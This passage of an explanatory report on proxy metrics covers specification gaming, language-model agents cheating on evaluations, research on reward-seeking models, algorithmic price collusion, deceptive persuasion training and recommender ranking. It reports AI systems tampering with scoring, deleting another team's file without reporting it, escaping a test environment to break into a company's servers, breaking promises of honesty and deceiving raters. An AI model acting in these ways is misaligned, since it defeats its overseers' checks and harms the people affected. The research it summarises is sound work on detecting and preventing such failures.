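Other agents exploit errors in the software. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter report both kinds of exploit in the arcade game Q*bert. Their agents were supposed to clear levels by hopping around a pyramid. One agent repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the edge after it, losing a life each time but earning enough points to win it back. Another agent finished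 the first level and kept hopping, but the game did not move on to the next. Instead, the tiles began to blink and the agent gained nearly a million points, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

Fixing the game's code would stop the agent that relied on the blinking tiles, but the agent that gave up lives for points would need a different reward, such as one for clearing levels.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that bugs matter outside simulators too, because a designer who overlooks one has made a false assumption about the world. The designer of a traffic-control system, for example, might assume that the routing software has no security holes, but a capable enough agent could find one.

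They also describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human ratings, an approach close to one of the remedies Clark and Amodei proposed for the boat. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it hovered between the object and the camera so that the raters thought it had succeeded. Asking people to judge the result removes the need to write down a reward, but it makes their approval the proxy. Assistants trained on user approval have a similar weakness.

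Most of these exploits count as successes if the only question is whether a learning algorithm can maximise a score. Krakovna and colleagues compare them with a move that astonished experts and helped AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, win its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The same ability to find solutions that people overlook produced both that move and the flipped block, but AlphaGo was optimising for winning at Go, which was exactly what its designers wanted.

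### More capable agents can do worse

Krakovna and colleagues warned that a strong algorithm might find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in four simulated environments: controlling traffic, choosing restrictions during a pandemic, managing a diabetic patient's blood glucose, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a goal and trained agents on flawed proxies for it. Some proxies gave the right concerns the wrong weights. Others replaced the goal with a related quantity or measured it in only part of the environment.

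The researchers varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their neural networks, the length of training, the precision of their actions and the accuracy of their observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the intended goal, though this did not happen with every proxy.

In the traffic environment, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. The goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks joined the motorway, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because joining would have slowed the many cars already on the motorway, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

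Performance on the goal dropped sharply once the networks passed a certain size, so tests on smaller agents would have given the designers false reassurance. Pan and colleagues used networks that are tiny by current standards and chose proxies they knew were flawed. Their experiments show that greater capability can turn a harmless flaw into a serious one, but not how often real designers choose flawed proxies by mistake.

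### How often language models cheat

A collection of 60 striking cases doesn't show how common the problem is, because people remember a burning boat that circles a lagoon but rarely collect examples of agents that did what their designers wanted. To measure how often agents fail this way, researchers have to test many systems on a fixed set of tasks and count the failures. By 2026 several organisations were doing so with language-model agents, which run commands and edit files to complete a task.

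Developers train many of these models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark automatically. For a coding task, the program (the *grader*) might run a set of tests and reward the model if they all pass. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that works, but a model can sometimes pass them without writing such code.

The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the tracker's tests, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. Gray Swan counts it as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams.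 It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. Small differences mean little in a test of this size. If all the scenarios count equally, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between 4% and 63% is far too large to explain this way.

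CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave higher figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists cheating rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest. The next lowest rate was 39%, so any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least that often, although OpenAI's newest model had the best result in Gray Swan's test. The two organisations tested different tasks and partly different models. A cheating rate therefore describes a model's behaviour in particular situations and isn't a general measure of its honesty.

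Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, models must find a hidden string of text by permitted methods. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

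NIST, the American standards agency, searched records of past evaluations for cheating and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. It cautions that its search tool may have missed some cases, so its counts show what the tool detected, not necessarily how often any model cheated.

These figures answer part of the objection, because cheating is common enough to appear in routine testing and some models usually cheat when a test gives them the chance. But testers often choose situations that make cheating possible, so the rates do not measure what share of ordinary work involves it. Gray Swan argues that agents come across such chances many times a day and that the rate should be very close to zero. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 50 chances a day would cheat about twice in a five-day week.

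The consequences can also extend beyond a test. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the solution to one of the test's tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, and both had low rates of cheating in Gray Swan's test. This does not contradict Pan and colleagues' results, because they trained stronger and weaker agents on the same flawed reward, while a developer can correct the reward or train against cheating before releasing a stronger model.

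### Following the grader

A model that rarely cheats may have learned to do what its developers intend, or it may do whatever earns a high mark and expect the test to penalise cheating. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a way to tell them apart. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

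Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed models' beliefs about what graders and users prefer by training the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. A second copy was trained on the reverse. The styles were equally correct, such as single or double quotation marks, so nothing else would explain a difference between the copies. If each copy wrote in the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

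The documents had to contrast the two parties' preferences, because when earlier versions described only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it. To check the revised method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Using the method on short Python tasks, the researchers identified the right party for all three.

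They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little during the run when the documents left out the grader and set users against OpenAI's leadership or another party.

In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described a grader that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

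The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. Most of the effect therefore came from the documents about an honest grader, which made a model that usually lied behave well. A developer who tested only the copy that had read those documents might have concluded that it was honest.

The results apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader. But a second experiment supports the results. When they applied the method to a copy of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

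Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot and behaved no worse than the normal version on questions unrelated to grading. It began to misbehave on those questions too when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

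### Why such habits spread in training

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already tries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the documentation for a language model, borrows an equation from population genetics to predict how fast this happens. In the training method it considers, the model gives several answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Let q be the share of answers that show some behaviour, such as cheating, and let g be how far their rewards lie above those of the other answers, in standard deviations. Then

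rate of change of log(q/(1 − q)) ≈ 2c · g · q(1 − q),

where c is a constant that depends on the training set-up. The group's average lies gq above the other answers. Answers with the behaviour therefore beat the average by g(1 − q), and the others fall short of it by gq. Multiplying each figure by how often those answers occur gives gq(1 − q) both times, which accounts for the 2 in the formula.

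For a given reward advantage, the odds of cheating grow in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers in which the model cheats. This product is about 0.01 when q is 1% and 0.25 when q is 50%, so the odds grow about 25 times faster at 50% than at 1%. A trick that a model almost never uses can therefore look harmless for much of a training run and then spread quickly.

A behaviour can also spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small artificial policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on the quality of the action and ignored a second trait. That trait became more common during training when it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones. Similarly, if models that reason about their graders tend to get higher marks, training will encourage that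 reasoning even though no designer chose to reward it.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Their paper, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, argues that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits to address their root cause.

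Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a developer spreads the same amount of training over 1,000 kinds of task instead of 10, a trick that works on only one kind gets a hundredth of the practice. Working out what the grader checks helps on every task, so it gets as much practice as before. Enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant in the model even if it is very rare at first. For each tenfold drop in its initial frequency, the variety needed grows by a roughly constant factor.

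In 2016, Clark and Amodei hoped that experience with many games would help a system infer what people normally want from a game. The newer work suggests that training an agent on many graded tasks could instead teach it to look for the grader. Højmark and colleagues likewise doubt that broader training would be enough to remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences can score as well as one that follows its developers' intentions. Their o3 results fit the hypothesis about task variety but do not test it. The o3 versions came from a single run, so the results cannot separate the effect of more varied tasks from the effect of more training.

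## Pricing and selling algorithms in automated marketplaces

In spring 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, for more than a million dollars. Used copies cost about $35. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose laboratory wanted another copy, followed the listings and explained the prices in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

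Both sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used software to set their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $35 book passes $1 million after 44 rounds and $23 million after 57, which is about eight weeks at one round a day. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Prices then rose again, and Anderson (2011) reported in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that the price had reached $237.19 by 23 April.

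Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and was hoping its better customer ratings would attract a buyer despite the higher price. It would then have to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it needed a large markup. Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price reflects what the book is worth. Here each price depended only on the other, and neither seller had set an upper limit.

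Neither program learned anything or optimised a score, so this was a design error rather than the failure of a proxy metric. Other pricing programs learn from the profit each price brings in.

### Why competitors might keep prices high

Suppose two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. They set prices at the same time, over and over, and customers buy from one firm, the other or neither. In the standard model that several of the experiments below use, the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

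exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. A firm's profit per potential customer is its share multiplied by its price minus 1. Three cases matter most:

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.66, firm 2 stays at 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

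When both firms charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. This is the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium, which serves as the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92, the monopoly price. Two separate firms would also earn more at 1.92 than at 1.47, but each could earn even more for a while by undercutting the other.

Undercutting can become unprofitable when firms set prices repeatedly. A firm that undercuts gains about 0.07 immediately. If its rival responds by dropping to the competitive price for just one period, and the first firm has to match it, the first firm loses about 0.11 in that period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the loss outweighs the gain, so firms that expect retaliation have a reason to keep prices high, even if they never discuss it.

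Economists call it *collusion* when firms sustain high prices in this way, by punishing any firm that undercuts the others. Collusion is *tacit* if the firms reach it without communicating. High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the firms may have failed to find a more profitable price.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude by trial and error. They placed two programs in the market above and rewarded each only for its own profit. The programs could not communicate, had no information about demand and were not told to cooperate.

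Each program used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from choosing price a in state s, where the state is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + γ × highest Q in the next state].

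The *learning rate* α controls how much weight new experience gets. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and the discount factor γ was 0.95.

Suppose a program's table puts the value of a price cut at 6.5. The program tries the cut and earns 0.41, but the rival then lowers its own price, and the best entry in the resulting state is only 6.0. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.5 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 6.0), or about 6.44. The estimate falls even though the cut immediately earned more than usual, because the formula also includes the earnings expected from the next state onward.

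The programs picked prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate. A session ended once neither program's preferred prices had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. Average profits were between 70% and 90% for all the settings in their main grid. In the experiment they studied most closely, the average was 85%, or about 0.32 per firm in the table's terms.

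To test whether this was collusion, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of trained programs and forced one of them to undercut the other for a single period. The other program then cut its own price, for example to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78. Prices then rose gradually, and in most cases they returned to their earlier level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the retaliation made the forced cut unprofitable.

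The researchers also removed the conditions that collusion requires. When they set γ to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish anyone, also made only modest gains. The computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had earlier found high prices even among programs with no memory, but those programs may have charged too much because they had learned badly. Poor learning does not explain the high prices in the rest of the 2020 experiment, because its programs priced close to the competitive level when that was the only rational strategy.

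Extra competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The greatest obstacle was a rival that entered and left the market at random. With such a rival, the gain fell below 60%, and punishments became so mild that undercutting was often profitable.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The obvious objection is that the programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down, which would take about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) summarises two further criticisms, that the training is costly and that competitors can easily exploit such a program once a firm adopts it. The simulated market was also unusually simple. Both firms used the same kind of program, and neither had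 cost changes that the other couldn't see. In a real market, such hidden changes would make it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary price cut.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge these limits but point out that profits began to rise long before learning was complete, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. To test how well such training would carry over, they gave trained programs new opponents. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned applied only to their old opponents. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its earlier level. Training in advance would therefore shorten the delay considerably but not eliminate it.

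Evidence from real prices matters more here than further argument about simulations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German law requires stations to disclose their prices, which gave the researchers detailed data and lets stations monitor each other's prices.

No public list showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four measures used: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted sharply within four weeks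 of each other. About 20% of stations met the test, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, as the researchers would expect if the software had caused them.

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for a decision at the brand's headquarters, and estimated the effect of adoption that resulted from such decisions. The method assumes that headquarters did not raise margins in some other way at the same time.

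Adopting the pricing software raised margins (price minus cost) by roughly 15%. The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. Better demand forecasting should also have helped stations without rivals, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Once every station in a market had adopted, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase.

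That resembles the punishment in the simulations, but the researchers could not inspect the software. They do not know whether it learned to collude, or whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, a study of online retailers, offers another explanation. In its model, simple rules that respond automatically to a rival's price can raise prices even when firms compete without colluding. A firm gains little from cutting its price if it expects its rival's software to match the cut within minutes. The German data are good evidence that widespread adoption raised margins, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to raise them.

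### Language models as price setters

A language model needs no long training period in the market, which removes the main practical objection. Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same kind of simulated market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits. It also received the notes it had written in the previous period, because the model kept no other memory between calls. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program.

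Over the last 50 periods, the agents priced above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on a few words in their instructions. Prices were substantially higher when the instructions repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability than when they included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more units. With the profitability wording, total profits came close to the monopoly level. In some runs, prices even exceeded the monopoly level, and both firms would have earned more by charging less. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since they could correctly state how price affects sales when the researchers asked.

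Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of these were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences raised prices or only accompanied high ones, the researchers rewound the simulations to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and ran them again. The agents then set much higher prices. Such notes can therefore raise prices, but so few sentences mentioned price wars that other causes probably contributed too.

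The agents also responded to each other's price changes in a pattern consistent with reward and punishment. The main result held when demand was noisy, when the two firms used different algorithms and, in an August 2026 version of the paper, when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4. All of these markets were simulated, but Fish and colleagues say that Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu and airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

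Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model agents ran firms that chose how much of several products to sell. Without communicating directly, the agents each concentrated on different products.

### When the owner gets what it wants

If a shop owner wants profit and a program raises it by keeping prices high, the proxy has worked for the owner, but buyers are worse off. In the model above, moving from competitive to monopoly pricing raises each product's price by 31% and cuts the share of potential customers who buy anything from 94% to 73%.

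If an owner wants to make money lawfully, a reward for profit alone captures only part of that goal. If the program's behaviour exposes the company to a lawsuit, the proxy has failed the owner as well. Whether it does depends on the law. Clark and Ershov explain that competition law in most countries focuses on explicit communication between competitors. A company that adopts pricing software on its own does not break rules against such communication, even if its program and a rival's then settle on high prices.

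The early American lawsuits concern companies that shared a supplier. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs filed more than 20 suits against RealPage, claiming that its software, which helps landlords set rents, allowed them to coordinate. A similar suit accused hotel operators in Las Vegas of coordinating through software called Rainmaker. Lawyers call this *hub-and-spoke* collusion, in which competitors need not contact each other because each deals with the same central company. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) discusses software for landlords and cites a statement that the US government submitted in another such case, *Duffy v. Yardi*.

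Competition law is harder to apply to programs that collude without a shared supplier. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators could obtain a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated version of its market, much as the researchers did with their forced price cuts. This would be more direct than inferring a manager's intentions. Language models complicate the idea, because instructions that look harmless can produce very different prices. Fish and colleagues cite Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who told an antitrust conference in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

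### Models trained to win customers and votes

Sellers also use language models to write advertisements, where the likely harm is deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

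They compared each trained model with its original version in two ways. The simulated audience chose between the two models' messages, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems such as claims that the product description did not support. With text feedback, the results were as follows:

| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Problem checked | Rate before training | Rate after training |
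|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Populist rhetoric also became more common in both models' campaign statements, as did encouragement of unsafe behaviour in their social media posts. The one exception to the pattern was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

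The paper's abstract gives a stronger impression than these figures do. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3 percentage points raised misrepresentation by 5.7% in relative terms, while the method that raised misrepresentation by 14.0% increased sales by 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures also combine results from different models.

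Some of the changes are also very small. El and Zou tested the sales models on 1,024 products, so Llama's 14.0% rise amounts to about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen's social media result, a rise from 17 false posts to about 49, is much less likely to be due to chance.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. Human participants compared product descriptions from the original Llama model and the one trained with text feedback, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had preferred them 55.9% of the time. But this test covered only one model and one task, and participants spent no money and only said which description would make them more likely to buy.

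Whether a misleading pitch is a proxy failure depends on what the seller wanted. If the seller cares only about sales, the training worked and the customer is harmed, as with collusion. El and Zou, however, instructed the models to stay truthful. A company that gives this instruction wants pitches to be both honest and persuasive, but the audience's choice measures only whether they persuade. A pitch that invents a silicone case can raise the score while defeating the company's goal, and it may also break consumer protection law.

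Proxy failures can also harm buyers who let an AI agent shop for them. The agent's choice is supposed to reflect what the buyer would want, but it may also reflect biases in the model, such as a preference for certain wording. *Institutional AI* describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, with no agreement between them, independently learned complementary ways to exploit such biases, leaving consumers worse off.

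## How video and feed recommenders turn behaviour into a ranking

El and Zou trained their models on one signal, the audience's choice between two messages. A video or social media recommender learns from many signals, including clicks, minutes watched, replies and complaints. To rank a feed, it has to combine them into one number per item, and someone has to decide how much each signal counts.

X, formerly Twitter, made this process unusually easy to follow in August 2026 by publishing the code that ranks its For You feed, including the weight it gives each signal. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of that code, describes what happens when a user opens the app.

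### From a few thousand posts to 35

X first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, uses a learned profile of the user, together with the user's recent activity, to find posts by strangers. Replying to posts about football can therefore change which posts become candidates as well as their order. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*).

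A ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each remaining post. It estimates how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, follow its author, mute its author or report it. It also estimates some quantities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The system multiplies each prediction p by a weight w and adds up the results:

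score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The model learns the predictions from data, but X sets the weights in a configuration file.

X then multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, along with those of replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. An author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, but the second gets 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. X can also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around 15th or 16th place, which gives it a chance to find an audience. Another step spreads out very similar posts. The system keeps the top 50 posts, drops any that fail a final visibility check, and shows 35, with advertisements between them.

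Each of the sixty predictions is about a single post, so none measures the variety of the feed. If X sorted by the weighted sum alone, a favourite author who had posted eight times that morning could fill much of the screen. The adjustments are fixed rules that protect variety.

### Three targets, three winners

YouTube changed its target more than once, and a small example shows why the choice matters. An *impression* is one showing of a video's title and picture to one user. Suppose a recommender has to choose among three videos:

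| Video | Click probability | Minutes watched after a click | Satisfied viewers | Minutes per impression | Satisfied minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.05 | 10 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.04 | 15 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.12 |

A recommender that ranks by clicks puts A first. Perhaps A has an exciting title, and most people leave once they see what it contains. Ranking by watch time puts C first, although four in five of its viewers come away dissatisfied. If the system counts only the minutes that satisfied viewers watch, B wins easily. (The last column assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for equally long.)

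In 2012, YouTube changed its recommender's target from views to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, wrote in a 2021 company blog post that views immediately fell by 20% when the recommender began using watch time.

Goodrow's post also describes YouTube's next target, "valued watchtime". YouTube surveys some viewers, asking them to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if the rating is four or five. Most people never answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings. A survey answer is a *stated preference*, meaning what users say they want when asked, rather than what their behaviour suggests. For most viewers, though, the ranking relies on a predicted answer, which is again a proxy.

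### How YouTube's model learned watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes the system that YouTube built around watch time. It had the usual two stages, the first trained to predict which video a user would watch next and the second to predict watch time per impression.

Watch time is hard to predict because most impressions lead to no click, and so to no watching. YouTube's engineers adapted *logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting whether something will happen. It outputs the logarithm of the *odds*, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Normally every training example counts equally. In YouTube's version, as *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains, a clicked impression counts in proportion to how long the user watched, and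 an impression without a click counts as 1.

A short calculation shows why this works. Take N impressions that look the same to the model. Suppose k of them led to clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ that add up to T. Training looks for the probability p that maximises

T log p + (N − k) log(1 − p).

The maximum is where the derivative, T/p − (N − k)/(1 − p), equals zero. Rearranging gives the odds:

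p/(1 − p) = T/(N − k).

The average watch time per impression is E = T/N, and the click probability is P = k/N. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by N turns the odds into

E/(1 − P).

If users click on only a few per cent of what they see, the click rate P is small, so 1 − P is close to 1 and the odds are close to E, the expected minutes per impression. The recommender can therefore estimate E by raising e to the power of the model's output.

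For the three videos above, the method gives 0.25, 0.53 and 0.63 minutes, against true values of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60. The order is right, but the method overestimates A by 25% and the other two by 4% or 5%. The overestimate is always a larger percentage for videos that attract more clicks, so the formula still slightly favours clicks even though it was designed to replace them.

According to a summary of *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), deep networks predicted watch time better than YouTube's earlier, simpler methods, and larger networks did better still. The tests compared predicted watch time with actual watch time, so they show that YouTube got better at pursuing its proxy, but not whether viewers were any happier.

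### Predicting several outcomes at once

By 2019, Google's engineers had stopped relying on one outcome to rank videos. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking model with several objectives that can compete. *Zhao 2019*, a set of notes on the paper, divides these objectives into engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, such as likes and shares. Likes and shares are still recorded behaviour. A like may be better evidence of satisfaction than a click, but people also press "like" out of politeness or loyalty.

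When one model predicts many things, what it learns about clicks may interfere with what it learns about likes. The engineers gave the model a set of smaller networks, called experts, and had it learn a separate mixture of them for each prediction. The click and like predictions can then share what is useful to both and keep the rest separate.

The system's own choices also affect its training data. People often click on the first video in a list partly because it comes first. A model that doesn't account for this will treat those clicks purely as interest in the video and put it first again. The engineers added a small separate component that learns the effect of position during training, so that the main model can learn the effect of the video itself. The system ignores position when it ranks videos for users.

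The recommender must still combine the model's estimates into one score, and the ranking depends heavily on how it weights them. Suppose it ranks the three videos by expected minutes plus w times the probability that an impression produces a satisfied viewer. That probability is 0.10 for A, 0.045 for B and 0.008 for C.

| Minutes that one satisfied viewer is worth (w) | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
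| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.61 | C |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 | B |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.66 | A |

Any of the three videos can rank first with the same predictions and data, depending on the weights. A very high weight on satisfaction puts A, the video with the most clicks, first again. Only half of A's viewers like it, but so many people click that it still has the largest number of satisfied viewers. Adding a satisfaction signal therefore doesn't determine what the system should recommend.

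Companies usually settle such questions with experiments in which they give some users a version with new weights and compare them with users who have the old one. Covington and Adams report that YouTube continually tuned its ranking formula this way. But somebody has to choose the measure that decides the experiment. If a company keeps new weights only when total watch time goes up, watch time remains the target, whatever else is in the formula.

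YouTube has continued to use ranking models that predict several outcomes. In *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, Gilmer, Wei and colleagues (2023) studied one of these models because training became more likely to break down as such models grew. YouTube also applies some rules that don't depend on the predictions. Since 2019, it has reduced recommendations of videos that come close to violating its content policies, however well they might score.

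### Rewards beyond the next video

All these models score an item by the user's response to that item. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google instead used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chose candidates from millions of YouTube videos. The reward for a recommendation included what the user went on to watch over the next few hours, and ignored recommendations earned nothing.

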